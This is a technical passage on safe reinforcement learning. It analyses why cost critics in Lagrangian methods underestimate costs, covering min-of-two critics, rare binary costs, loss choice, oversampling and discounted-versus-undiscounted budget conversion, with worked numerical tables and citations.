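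Applying the rule unchanged to cost makes the underestimation worse. With two critics and independent errors of ±0.5, the smaller prediction for a single action is 0.25 too low on average, even before the policy chooses an action. The table shows the bias when the policy then chooses between two actions with equal true costs by picking the one with the lower predicted cost. The last column gives the limit if the error recurs at every step with γ = 0.99.

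| Predicted cost used for each action | Average error of the chosen action | Limit after bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | −0.25 | −24.8 |
| Smaller of two critics | −0.44 | −43.3 |
| Mean of two critics | −0.19 | −18.6 |
| Larger of two critics | +0.06 | +6.2 |

The cost equivalent of TD3's rule is therefore to take the larger prediction, which in this example turns the underestimate into a slight overestimate. This depends on the critics making different errors. If they make identical errors half the time, the average error with the larger prediction is −0.09, so the cost is underestimated again. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues gave a Lagrangian method two cost critics and used the larger prediction on two robot navigation tasks, the underestimation shrank but did not disappear. They attribute this to correlation between the two networks.

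The smaller-of-two rule also causes ranking errors, because it lowers uncertain predictions the most. Suppose a familiar action has a true cost of 1 and errors of ±0.1, and an unfamiliar one has a true cost of 1.5 and errors of ±2. The smaller of two predictions averages 0.95 for the familiar action and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one, so the action with the higher true cost usually gets the lower estimate. For rewards, the same property is an advantage because, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, it leads the policy towards states whose value the critics estimate with little error.

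Unlike the bias from the policy's choices, the bias from this rule persists when λ = 0. If the dual update uses the critic's estimates, this bias can help keep the multiplier at zero.

*Max-Min Throughput in RSMA-Aided SWIPT for Sustainable Internet of Underground Things* (2026) applies the rule to cost critics. It trains a controller for a drone that serves buried sensors, with one cost for a data-rate requirement and another for the drone's remaining energy. Each cost has two critics, and the target uses the smaller prediction. If a higher cost means a worse violation, as is usual, this makes violations look less serious than they are. By contrast, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues takes the smaller prediction only for reward and trains each cost critic on its own target.

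### Critics that fall far below zero

True costs in these problems are never negative, but an ordinary neural network can output any number. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) encountered this problem in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* when setting up SAC-Lagrangian (SAC with a Lagrange multiplier) as a baseline. Each step cost 0 or 1 and γ was 0.99, so every true discounted cost lay between 0 and 100. Without a lower limit on the cost critic's output, its estimates fell to about −800 and the agent's return collapsed.

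Noise of a fixed size can't explain a prediction of −800. By the formula for accumulated errors, that prediction needs an average shortfall of at least 8 per step, eight times the largest real cost of a step, so the errors must have grown as the predictions fell. A likely mechanism is that the policy moves towards actions for which the buffer holds little data and the critic's extrapolations are lowest. Those predictions enter the targets and lower the critic's output further, which pushes the policy further towards such actions.

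In this run, the multiplier was updated from the observed costs of finished episodes, so the critic's errors caused harm through the policy step. At the crossing, the two routes differ by 2.4 in predicted reward. If errors make their predicted costs differ by tens or hundreds, reward has almost no influence on the choice unless λ is tiny.

The failure would have been different if the critic's estimates had been used to update the multiplier. With a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.035, an estimate of −800 lowers λ by about 29 in one update, which is enough to bring almost any multiplier to zero. The policy would then stop seeking negative cost estimates, but it would also stop avoiding real costs.

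Simsir and colleagues prevented the runaway by keeping the critic's predictions at or above zero. They applied the same floor to the algorithm of Wu and colleagues on two of their ten tasks. A floor removes only the impossible negative values, so the critic can still predict 0 for a policy whose discounted cost is 2.5.

### Comparing critics with test episodes

Fujimoto and colleagues compared reward critics' predictions, averaged over 10,000 states, with the discounted return of 1,000 test episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. DDPG, the algorithm on which TD3 is based, clearly overestimated reward on both simulated robots they tested.

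In the 100-episode comparison described earlier, Wu and colleagues tested the cost critic of SAC-Lagrangian on two tasks and found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction. Gao and colleagues tested PID Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO) on several tasks, with 1,000 episodes per measurement, and found that both methods consistently underestimated cost throughout training. PID Lagrangian adjusts λ using the current violation, the accumulated violation and the rate of change. CPO carries no multiplier from one update to the next. It limits how far each step can change the policy and solves a small constrained problem within that limit.

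Such a comparison is more precise with more episodes. If discounted cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the average is 0.3 for 100 episodes and about 0.1 for 1,000. The comparison is also fair only if the predictions are for the test episodes' starting states, not a different mix of states from the replay buffer.

Both papers plot the gap over training but give no number for it in the text, so the direction of the error is better documented than its size. Gao and colleagues also normalise costs to stabilise training, which makes it hard to compare their gaps with the budget of 25. Neither measurement separates the effect of minimisation from other sources of underestimation.

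### Does the underestimation cause the violations?

The case is strongest for algorithms that use the critic's average prediction as the dual signal, such as the off-policy method that Wu and colleagues analyse. An underestimate then enters the λ update directly, and the true cost settles above the budget.

Their experiments are consistent with this. Their algorithm trains several cost critics and adds a margin to the average prediction when the critics disagree. Without the margin, violations increased significantly, and on two tasks the agent never reached a policy that met the constraint. This shows that the estimate matters, but it doesn't prove that the original estimate was too low, because adding a margin to an accurate estimate would also reduce cost. A sharper test is to compare the size of the violation with the size of the bias. If the bias is the cause and training has settled,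 the true discounted cost should exceed its limit by exactly as much as the critic underestimates it.

Wu and colleagues also gave three other off-policy methods more training updates per step of experience. Returns improved, but constraint satisfaction did not. Extra updates should have helped a critic that was merely undertrained, so this result fits a persistent bias better, although it doesn't show where the bias comes from.

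*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) extends the diagnosis to off-policy Lagrangian methods in general and attributes their frequent constraint violations to underestimated costs. That claim is too broad if it means an error in the signal that updates the multiplier, because not all of these methods use the critic for that update. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adjusts its multiplier using the agent's average cost in the last training epoch. The SAC-Lagrangian baseline of Simsir and colleagues also uses observed episode costs. The same critic can therefore affect two algorithms with the same name quite differently.

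The link between minimisation and underestimation is weaker for the methods that Gao and colleagues measured. Their theoretical argument concerns Q-learning and policies that follow the gradient of an action-value critic. Their experiments use on-policy algorithms, which fit a state-value critic to the costs that followed each state under the current policy. The critic's targets contain no minimum over actions and rely largely on observed costs. Thrun and Schwartz suggested that using more observed rewards in the target would weaken the effect they described. The underestimation that Gao and colleagues found may be real, but minimisation doesn't obviously explain it.

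It is also doubtful that this underestimation reaches the multiplier. PID Lagrangian appears to update λ from observed costs. Simsir and colleagues describe it as adapting λ to observed violations, although they describe Wu and colleagues' critic-driven method the same way. Gao and colleagues propose a variant that updates λ from the current policy's cost plus a term calculated from cost advantages, and this added term gives the critic a direct influence on λ. CPO also starts from the current policy's cost, which implementations normally average over sampled episodes, and uses the critic to predict how a policy step will change that cost.

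If observed costs determine λ, a uniform underestimate is harmless, but the critic can still cause violations by underestimating the cost of dangerous states or actions more than that of safe ones. An experiment by Gao and colleagues gives some evidence of this. Their method adds an extra cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones. When they replaced that extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. If the only problem were that all predictions were too low, 5 should have worked at least as well as 3, unless it overcorrected.

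Something other than minimisation must then explain at least part of the underestimation in on-policy critics. When costs are falling, a critic's lag behind the changing policy is unlikely to be the cause, because the critic would reflect the higher costs of earlier policies and overestimate. Rare costs are a more plausible cause, because a critic can miss them even if its target contains no minimum and the policy never uses its predictions.

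## Underestimation when costs are rare and binary

When costs are rare, almost every transition pushes the critic's predictions towards zero. Some of the resulting underestimation comes from slow learning and fades as the critic trains on more costs. The rest comes from the network, the observations or the loss function, and persists however much data the agent collects.

In the running example, one step in forty is costly, so a batch of 256 transitions contains about six costly ones and almost always at least one. If only one transition in 1,000 is costly, the chance that a batch contains none is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%.

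### Why rare costs slow the critic down

Batches without costs don't bias the critic by themselves. About three in four batches contain no costs and lower its predictions, but a batch with one costly transition contains costs at four times the true rate and raises them by much more. With uniform sampling and a squared-error loss, the average update is correct. The critic underestimates because a network's outputs usually start near zero, below the true cost, and it has only a few noisy examples from which to learn higher values.

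An estimate that is right on average can still be too low in most runs. Suppose an action causes a cost once in 1,000 attempts. After 500 attempts, the cost has not yet occurred in 61% of runs, and a critic fitted to data from those runs predicts zero. In the other runs, the observed rate is at least one in 500, twice the true rate.

One-step targets add a further delay. Suppose a fixed route ends in a cost of 1, every prediction starts at zero, and each round of updates replaces every prediction on the route with its target. After the first round, the costly step has a prediction of 1 and the rest are still zero. The second round gives the step before it a prediction of 0.99. The prediction for a state 50 steps before the cost stays at zero for 50 rounds, then reaches its correct value of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 in round 51.

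Real critics move only part of the way to the target. If each round closes 10% of the gap, the prediction 50 steps back after n rounds is 0.61 times the probability of at least 51 heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time:

| Rounds of updates | Share of the correct value |
|---|---|
| 51 | almost 0% |
| 400 | 4% |
| 510 | 52% |
| 650 | 97% |

The critic's predicted cost stays near zero for hundreds of rounds and then rises fairly quickly. Replay lengthens this delay, because a batch of 256 from a buffer of a million transitions includes any given transition about once in 3,900 batches. Using a neural network shortens the delay, because the network generalises between similar states.

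*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem using a rare reward. In its test task, the agent must choose the right action n times in a row to earn a reward of 1, and any mistake ends the episode. Random behaviour succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, about once in 1,000 episodes for n = 10. The agent learned exponentially faster when it replayed transitions in a well-chosen order than when it replayed them uniformly.

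On-policy critics largely avoid the step-by-step delay because they learn from sums of observed costs. If one transition in 1,000 is costly, a batch of 20,000 steps also contains about 20 costly transitions. Rarity alone is therefore a weak explanation for underestimation that lasts throughout on-policy training, unless the costs are concentrated in a few states or one of the persistent errors is also present.

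### Errors that more data does not remove

A network may be unable to represent a small hazard. Suppose 1% of a patch of floor is hazardous, the cost is 1 inside the hazard and 0 outside, and the network gives nearly the same output across the whole patch. The best fit under squared error is 0.01 everywhere, which is 0.99 too low in the hazard and 0.01 too high around it. The average is correct, but the estimates don't show the policy where the hazard is. The average also becomes too low if the policy visits the hazard more often than it appears in the training data.

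There is some evidence that cost critics map hazards inaccurately. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared critics' maps of predicted cost with the true hazards in a car-driving task. The error in the maps' gradients was 0.58 for a standard critic and 0.10 for the paper's own critic, which adjusts its training according to its uncertainty. The comparison doesn't show whether rare costs caused the standard critic's errors.

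Hidden state has a similar effect. Suppose two situations look identical to the critic, but one of them, which occurs 5% of the time, leads to a cost of 1 on the next turn. The best single prediction is 0.05, which is 0.95 too low in the dangerous situation. More data doesn't correct this error, because 0.05 is the true average across the two situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) addresses this by adding a learned summary of the past to the critic's input.

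The loss function can make even the average prediction wrong. Squared error is smallest at the mean of the targets, but absolute error is smallest at their median, which is zero for a binary cost with a probability below one half. The Huber loss, a popular compromise, is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold τ and linear beyond it. The linear part limits the influence of outliers, which here are the rare costs the critic needs to learn.

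Suppose the target is M with probability p and zero otherwise, where M is well above τ and p is below one half. At the best Huber fit q, the downward pull of the zeros, (1 − p)q, equals the capped upward pull of the costs, pτ. Therefore

q = τp/(1 − p)

and M has dropped out. One action in a test by Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, pays 100 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 1, but a Huber loss with τ = 1 settles at about 0.01. They used squared error.

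A single cost of 0 or 1 doesn't trigger this bias at τ = 1, because no error exceeds the threshold, but a discounted sum of future costs can. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck in a hazard for 20 steps, at a discounted cost of 18.2. The correct prediction beforehand is 0.18, but minimizing the Huber loss gives 0.01.

*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) notes that Huber-like losses are common in deep reinforcement learning and are usually applied to each sampled error, not to the average error in a state. In a problem small enough to store every value in a table, a Huber loss on the average error would still have the true expected return as its solution.

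### A late rise in λ

If the critic supplies the dual signal, its slow start can first remove the penalty on cost and later make that penalty too large. Suppose every decision resembles the crossing, so that the robot goes straight, with a true cost of 60 per episode, whenever λ is below about 1.21. The estimate starts at zero and closes 2% of the gap to the true cost before each dual update. To leave discounting aside, take the estimate as already converted to cost per episode. With λ starting at 1, η = 0.035 and a budget of 25, the result is:

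| Dual update | True cost | Estimated cost | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 60 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 26 | 60 | 24.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 27.3 | 0.18 |
| 37 | 60 | 31.6 | 1.35 |

An accurate estimate would have raised λ to 2.2 in the first update. With the underestimate, λ does not pass 1.21 until update 37. By then, at 20 episodes per update, the robot has run 740 episodes at more than twice its budget.

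Suppose the robot then takes every detour and its true cost drops to 10. If the estimate falls as slowly as it rose, it stays above 25 for another 18 updates while λ climbs to about 3.2. λ then needs about 20 more updates to return to 1.21. The lag that caused the violations therefore also causes a period of excess caution. Both are temporary, unlike the effect of a persistent underestimate large enough to hold λ at zero.

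Updating λ from observed costs removes this delay, but the policy update still depends on the critic. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) constructs a one-step problem in which the cost predictor fails to predict the cost of an unsafe action. The observed costs raise λ without limit, but the policy stays unsafe because the predicted costs don't distinguish the unsafe action from safe ones.

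### Can an over-cautious policy recover?

Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) write in *SB-TRPO* that recovery from over-cautious behaviour is difficult once penalties have grown, "particularly under sparse or binary cost signals". They say this in their introduction and don't test it. In their discussion, they instead say recovery is difficult because λ can never decrease when the budget is zero.

The dual update supports the budget explanation. Estimated costs can't be negative if they come from observations, so with d = 0 no update can lower λ, however frequent the costs are. With a positive budget, λ can fall by at most ηd per update, but its increases have no such limit. For a budget of 1 and η = 0.035, one update at a cost of 40 raises λ by 1.365, and reversing it takes 39 updates with no cost at all. Designers tend to set small budgets for rare and serious events, which makes slow recovery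 look like an effect of rarity.

Their experiments also fit this account. All the Lagrangian baselines had a budget of zero. On a goal-reaching task, the TRPO-Lagrangian baseline earned an average reward of 0.11 at a cost of 17, while SB-TRPO, which has no multiplier, earned 2.4 at a cost of 18. The baseline's λ was still rising at that cost of 17. The experiments did not vary how often costs occurred or test whether a policy that started out cautious could recover.

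Rare costs could still hinder recovery by making the critic's errors harder to correct. If the critic overestimates the danger of an area, a cautious agent stays away and collects no data to correct the estimate. The rarer the costs, the more safe visits it would take to show that the estimate is too high.

### Tests with sparse cost signals

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of sparse costs. Its data are fixed recordings that stop at the first unsafe step, so an unsafe episode has a single cost of 1 at its end. The method trains a network to predict an episode's total cost from the steps so far, and treats each change in the prediction as the cost of that step. If the prediction goes from 0.1 to 0.6 to 0.9 and the episode ends unsafely, the three steps get costs of 0.1, 0.5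 and 0.4. The last cost includes a correction of 0.1 to make the total 1.

The same learner then trained on either the original or the redistributed costs. Redistribution reduced violations about fivefold across a highway-driving task and a robot-arm task. In the highway task, the critic trained on the original costs predicted almost no cost except at the final unsafe position, even when the car was already dangerously close to another car.

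This is good evidence that sparse costs can harm a critic, but the critic's errors did not enter the λ update, which used the average cost in each batch. The experiment also changed more than sparsity. Redistribution moves costs earlier, where discounting shrinks them less, so even a perfect critic would predict more cost near the start of an unsafe episode.

TraCeS, the method in *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), uses even less information. It receives one label per trajectory, safe or unsafe, and has no access to the cost function or the budget. It models the probability that the whole trajectory is safe as a product of one score per step, each between 0 and 1. If a step lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.45, its score is 0.5, and the negative logarithm of that score, 0.69, is the step's cost. Both the policy and the cost critic receive a summary of the trajectory so far, because the same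 step may be harmless early in an episode and exceed the budget later.

On all 12 control tasks, the average true cost of the policies trained with TraCeS was below the hidden budget of 25. Their rewards were usually somewhat lower than those of a PPO-Lagrangian agent with access to the true costs. On one circle-driving task, for example, TraCeS earned a reward of 43.2 at a cost of 16.2, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 46.6 at a cost of 21.5. The inferred costs peaked in the five steps after the trajectory crossed the budget, so TraCeS attributed some of the violation to actions that came too late to cause it. These results show that policies trained on sparse labels can still satisfy constraints well, but Low and Kumar didn't measure the critic's bias, and the underlying costs were not particularly rare.

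Bethell and colleagues state that critics are "fragile under sparse or noisy cost signals", citing *Learning to be Safe* (2020), but they don't vary sparsity themselves. *Learning to be Safe* reports, in describing its implementation, that a smaller buffer of more recent data seemed to give better estimates of failure probability. That observation is as much about old data as about rare failures.

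Kanwar and colleagues tested what happens when SB-TRPO, which normally has no critics, gets one for reward and one for cost:

| Task | Reward without critics | Reward with critics | Cost without critics | Cost with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Button | 1.9 | 5.0 | 15 | 36 |
| Car Goal | 1.1 | 5.9 | 16 | 38 |
| Point Goal | 2.4 | 5.0 | 18 | 25 |

They suggest that the reward critic was fairly accurate, while the cost critic gave weak or delayed feedback about rare events. This is plausible, but they added both critics at once, so a better reward signal alone could have led the agent to take more risks. Removing the critics from two related algorithms had no clear effect.

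Shmueli and Shperberg provide a rare direct comparison of multipliers updated from predicted and observed costs. Their agents learn inside a world model, a learned simulator that also predicts costs. In a StarCraft battle with eight soldiers on each side, each lost soldier cost 1 and the budget was zero. After 100,000 steps, λ had reached 0.22 using predicted costs and 0.54 using observed ones. The average cost was 2.49 with predicted costs and 2.05 with observed ones, but the spread between runs was about 0.4.

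Over a 14-step window, the model predicted a third less cost than actually occurred. With a budget of zero, λ is essentially the step size times the sum of all past cost estimates, so that error alone would have produced a λ of about 0.36 if the true costs had been the same. The predicted costs were also discounted, and the predictions started from the middle of stored episodes, which could account for much of the remaining gap.

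Sparse costs are also not clearly the reason the model underpredicts by a third. The part of the model that predicts each step's cost had a bias of less than 1% on the soldier task. The model also underpredicted by 35% for a running robot with a speed limit, whose costs Shmueli and Shperberg class as dense. Yet costs were more frequent in the soldier task, which they class as sparse. The team lost about two soldiers in roughly 33 steps, while the robot was speeding on about 17 steps in 1,000.

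A cleaner experiment would keep the policy and its expected cost fixed and vary only how often costs occur. For example, a cost of 1 on one step in 40 and a cost of 10 on one step in 400 both average 25 per episode. One could then compare the critics' errors and, in a separate run, how λ changes over training. None of these studies ran such an experiment, and neither did Wu and colleagues or Gao and colleagues when they measured underestimation.

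### Oversampling costly transitions

The simplest remedy is to train the critic on more examples of costs. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports that adding 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe to the buffer before training reduced failures for every method on a car-navigation task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and samples from them at a fixed ratio, because violations become rarer as the policy improves and a single buffer would gradually lose them.

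Prioritised replay (Schaul et al.) instead draws transitions more often when their last prediction error was large. This finds costly transitions without labels, but it can be slow to pass their costs back to earlier steps. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, the step before a cost has no error when the algorithm first replays it. Once the critic has learned the cost, that step has an error, but the algorithm doesn't update its priority until it draws the step again.

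Oversampling costly transitions can also make the critic overestimate the probability of a cost if the same action in the same state only sometimes causes one. Suppose costly transitions make up one in 1,000 of the buffer but half of each batch. This multiplies the odds of a cost by 999. For an action with a true 1% chance of causing a cost, the odds go from 1:99 to about 10:1, and the critic learns a probability of 91%.

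Importance weights correct this by counting oversampled transitions for less. Schaul and colleagues weight a transition by (1/(N·P))^β, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer, P is the probability of drawing this one and β sets the strength of the correction. They increase β gradually to 1 during training, so the early correction is only partial:

| Strength of correction, β | Learned probability when the true one is 1% |
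|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 1% |

If an action always has the same cost and next state, oversampling doesn't distort that action's target, and only changes how often the critic trains on it. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof therefore use priorities only to choose a state and action, then draw one of the recorded outcomes for that pair with equal probability. In a gridworld with a reward of 100 for the goal and a penalty of 300 for falling into a hole, agents late in training reached the goal in 62% of episodes with ordinary prioritised replay, 87% with the corrected method and 86% with uniform replay. Exact repeats of a state are rare in robot control, so the method has to group similar states there and can only be as accurate as the grouping.

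Some designers may want this bias. *Replay For Safety* (2021) proposes choosing the replay probabilities so that the learner settles on a safer policy. In a Lagrangian method, though, a critic that inflates 1% to 91% can raise λ far above what the constraint requires. Even with an accurate critic, averaging predictions over the oversampled batch would distort the dual update, just as averaging over old replay data does. The 2024 method with a learned summary of the past computes that update only from recent buffer entries.

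## Discounted critics and undiscounted episode budgets

A cost critic can predict discounted cost perfectly and still make the dual update wrong, because discounted predictions and undiscounted episode budgets are on different scales. The usual remedy is to rescale the budget, but this is exact only if the expected cost is the same at every step. The rescaled budget is too strict when costs come early and too loose when they come late, since discounting can remove almost all of the late costs.

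### One policy on two scales

Suppose the robot in the running example has an expected cost of 0.025 per step. Over 1,000 steps this adds up to 25, exactly the budget, but the discounted cost is only about 2.5. An algorithm that compares 2.5 with 25 treats this policy as if it used a tenth of its budget. This has the same effect as a scale error with κ = 0.1, so a positive λ stops changing only when the true cost is 250, or one unsafe interaction every four steps.

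Many tasks never reach that point. If a policy that ignores cost has a true cost of 60, the critic correctly predicts about 6, so λ drops from 1 to 0 within two updates and the constraint has no effect.

The opposite mistake makes the agent too cautious. If a designer converts the budget to a discounted value of 2.5 but updates λ from observed episode costs, the undiscounted cost has to fall to 2.5.

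A discounted critic matches the constraint if the designer wants to limit discounted cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines that problem with a separate discount factor for cost and a threshold on the discounted cost, averaged over starting states. A mismatch arises when the threshold comes from a benchmark that counts the cost of every step in full. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use navigation and locomotion tasks that all have 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25. The implementations train their value functions on discounted targets, while the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs.

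### Converting the budget

If the expected cost is the same on each of T steps, a budget of d allows d/T per step. Discounting these costs and summing the geometric series gives the converted budget:

d_γ = d(1 − γᵀ)/(T(1 − γ))

With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 2.5, which is the figure to compare with the critic's prediction at the start of an episode. When γᵀ is negligible, as it is here, the formula simplifies to (d/T)/(1 − γ).

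*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the off-policy algorithm CVPO, gives this formula and states that it assumes an equal probability of violating the constraint at each time step. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) derives the same conversion for costs that occur uniformly. Its exploration tasks allow a dangerous action on one step in ten, so the short form gives a limit of 0.1/0.01 = 10.

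The idea also works for rewards. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) minimise a cost such as control effort while keeping the reward above a floor. They divide the required reward per step by 1 − γ, so a floor of 0.9 per step would become 90 at γ = 0.99. They introduce this conversion for tasks that never end and whose state distribution doesn't change over time.

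One can also rescale the prediction and leave the budget as a rate. *SCPO* (2023) describes a cost value that multiplies each step's cost by 1 − γ before discounting, which keeps the value at or below 1 for binary costs. On that scale the robot's prediction is 0.025, which equals the budget rate of 25/1,000. This version depends just as much on when costs occur.

### Costs that come early or late

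Suppose the robot still has 25 costs per episode, but they are spread evenly over the first 100 steps. Their discounted value is about 15.8, more than six times the converted budget, so λ rises even though the policy meets the real budget exactly. If the timing stays the same, λ keeps rising until the true cost drops to about 4.

If the 25 costs fall in the last 100 steps, their discounted value is about 0.002. Even a robot that is unsafe on every one of those steps has a discounted cost of only 0.007, so λ falls at every update until it reaches zero. A robot that is safe for the first 368 steps and unsafe on the remaining 632 has a discounted cost of 2.47, just inside the converted budget, but its true cost is 25 times the real budget.

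The policy step does take late costs into account once they are close, because it evaluates actions from whatever state the robot is in. But λ sets their weight, so they have no effect on the policy step when λ is zero.

Discounting can also make the critic rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose one route has a cost of 1 now, and the other commits the robot to ten consecutive costs of 1 starting 500 steps later. The critic correctly predicts discounted costs of 1 and about 0.06, so the second route appears much safer. Neither converting the budget nor updating λ from observed costs helps, because no value of λ corrects a ranking error. Such an error requires an early choice that the agent can't undo later, so it is probably less common than an error in the cost level.

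### Starting states or all states

The conversion formula applies to the critic's prediction at the start of an episode. Off-policy methods that use the critic as the dual signal often average its predictions over states from the replay buffer instead, where only one state in 1,000 is a starting state.

This changes which costs the dual update misses. A cost at step k, counting from zero, enters the prediction for every state up to and including that step. In an average over the whole episode, its total weight is

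(1 − γᵏ⁺¹)/(T(1 − γ))

whereas its weight in the starting prediction is γᵏ. In the running example, the conversion would be exact for any timing if every cost had a weight of 0.1. The weight in the whole-episode average starts at 0.001, reaches 0.095 by step 300 and then stays close to 0.1. The weight in the starting prediction begins at 1 and falls almost to zero.

For an accurate critic that knows how many steps remain, and with data from the current policy only, the dual signal for a true cost of 25 is:

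| When the 25 costs occur | Prediction at the start | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly throughout | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| In the first 100 steps | 15.85 | 0.93 |
| In the last 100 steps | 0.002 | 2.50 |

When the whole-episode average is compared with a converted budget of 2.5, it handles late costs almost perfectly. It handles early costs poorly, and with the same timing λ would stop changing at a true cost of about 67. For evenly spread costs, λ would stop changing at 27.7, a modest violation. Averaging over all states is therefore safer unless costs are concentrated near the start, although a buffer full of data from old policies adds the separate distortion described earlier.

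Lim and Yoo (2026) tested this kind of average in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*. They ran thousands of simulated robots in parallel for only 10 steps between policy updates. Different groups of robots were at different points in the episode, so each batch covered the whole episode. Lim and Yoo then estimated the current policy's cost both by adding up the observed costs from these 10-step pieces and by averaging the critic's predictions over the same states. They insist that the limit be on the same scale as the estimate, and they compare the critic's average with a limit on the critic's scale.

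Lim and Yoo tested both estimates with CPO on two goal-reaching tasks with a budget of 25, using 2,000 to 8,000 robots and no added safety margin. The average cost late in training was between 26.3 and 28.6 with observed costs, and between 27.8 and 29.9 with the critic. The critic's results are close to the 27.7 that the calculation above gives for evenly spread costs. The match may be a coincidence, because the observed-cost runs also exceeded the budget, and the critic learned from short, bootstrapped pieces of experience, which could have introduced other errors.

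### Early endings and time limits

The conversion needs a fixed episode length, T. FSRL, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, sets T to the maximum number of steps per episode in its version of CVPO. If episodes usually end sooner, the converted budget is too strict.

Suppose the robot tips over after 200 steps, which ends the episode, and has a cost of 0.025 per step until then. Its true cost is 5, a fifth of the budget, but its discounted cost is 2.17, close to the limit of 2.5 given by T = 1,000. With that limit, λ stops changing at a true cost of about 5.8 instead of 25. Using T = 200 would give a limit of 10.8. The correct T also changes during training if the policy learns to stay upright for longer, so a conversion that is right at the start can become wrong.

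A time limit raises a different problem, which is how to set the critic's last target. When an episode stops at step 1,000, the target can be c alone, which treats the limit as a real ending, or c + γQ_c(s′, a′), which treats it as an interruption. For a budget on a 1,000-step episode, the limit is a real ending because later costs don't count. But a critic that doesn't receive the time step as an input can't tell the last step from any other, so it learns a compromise across all of them.

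Suppose the robot's states reveal nothing about the time, and its cost is 0.025 on every step. If the algorithm treats the limit as an ending, one target in 1,000 omits the future, and the prediction V_c satisfies

V_c = 0.025 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V_c

This gives 2.27, which is 9% below the converted budget and allows a true cost of about 27.5. Treating the limit as an interruption gives 2.5, which is correct in this case.

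The choice matters more when episodes are short. With 100-step episodes and a budget of 2.5, the allowed cost per step is the same and the converted budget is 1.58:

| Treatment of the time limit | Predicted cost when the true cost is 2.5 | True cost at which λ comes to rest |
|---|---|---|
| A real ending | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| An interruption | 2.50 | 1.6 |

Neither treatment meets the budget of 2.5. The critic would need the current time as an input to predict 1.58 at the start of the episode and less as the episode runs out.

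### Which methods convert the budget

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the converted threshold both in its own algorithm and to compute its baselines' multipliers. Violations by its off-policy baselines, which pair SAC, TD3 or DDPG with a PID-controlled multiplier, therefore can't come from comparing 2.5 with 25. The on-policy baselines still satisfied the constraints better, so converting the budget was evidently not enough. Underestimation by the critic and uneven timing of costs are both possible explanations, and the experiments don't separate them.

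The FSRL code confirms that CVPO converts the budget. The gradient for λ is the difference between the converted budget and the predicted cost, averaged over states in a replay batch. The average over actions gives more weight to those that the improved policy would favour. The gradient therefore compares a threshold derived for starting states with an average over all states. For evenly spread costs in the running example, this mismatch causes an error of at most about 10%, compared with a tenfold error from not converting at all.

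*Feasible Actor-Critic* applies its converted limit to individual states, using a network that outputs a separate λ for each one. This makes the assumption of evenly spread costs more demanding. A policy with 100 dangerous steps in a 1,000-step episode meets the limit of one in ten, but if those steps form a single block, the predicted cost at the start of the block is 63, against a limit of 10. λ would grow in that state even though the policy is acceptable overall. Bohez and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for reward floors. A pendulum can't earn the required reward while it is still swinging up, so a fixed floor may be impossible to meet in those states, and they suggest that the floor could depend on the state.

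Other papers define the limit directly on the critic's scale. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* requires discounted cost, averaged over the states that the policy visits, to stay below d, and uses the same d in training and in tests. This is consistent if both measure discounted cost, but if the tests report episode totals, d has to be converted. The standard off-policy multiplier step that Liu and colleagues set out also needs a discounted limit, because it subtracts Q_c from d. The formula is wrong by a factor of ten if someone inserts the benchmark's limit of 25.

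The conversion is also unsuitable for methods that constrain the worst outcomes instead of the mean. WCSAC, an extension of SAC, estimates the distribution of future cost and constrains its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the highest-cost outcomes. Suppose each step of the running example independently has a 2.5% chance of a cost. The standard deviation is then 4.9 for the episode cost, or 20% of its mean, and 1.1 for the discounted cost, or 44% of its mean. Under a normal approximation, the worst tenth of episode costs average about 34. The worst tenth of discounted costs average 4.4, which becomes 44 when divided by the conversion factor of 0.1. A converted limit would be too strict here even though a cost is equally likely at every step. Tetteh and Fleming call the risk measures used in training and evaluation "related but not interchangeable", and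 compute theirs from the undiscounted costs of complete test episodes.

### A cost discount closer to one

Raising the critic's discount factor reduces the influence of timing. The last two columns of the table show the true cost at which λ comes to rest when the algorithm compares the starting prediction with the converted budget:

| γ | Converted budget | All costs in the first 100 steps | All costs in the last 100 steps |
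|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 3.9 | λ falls to zero |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 16.6 | 40.9 |
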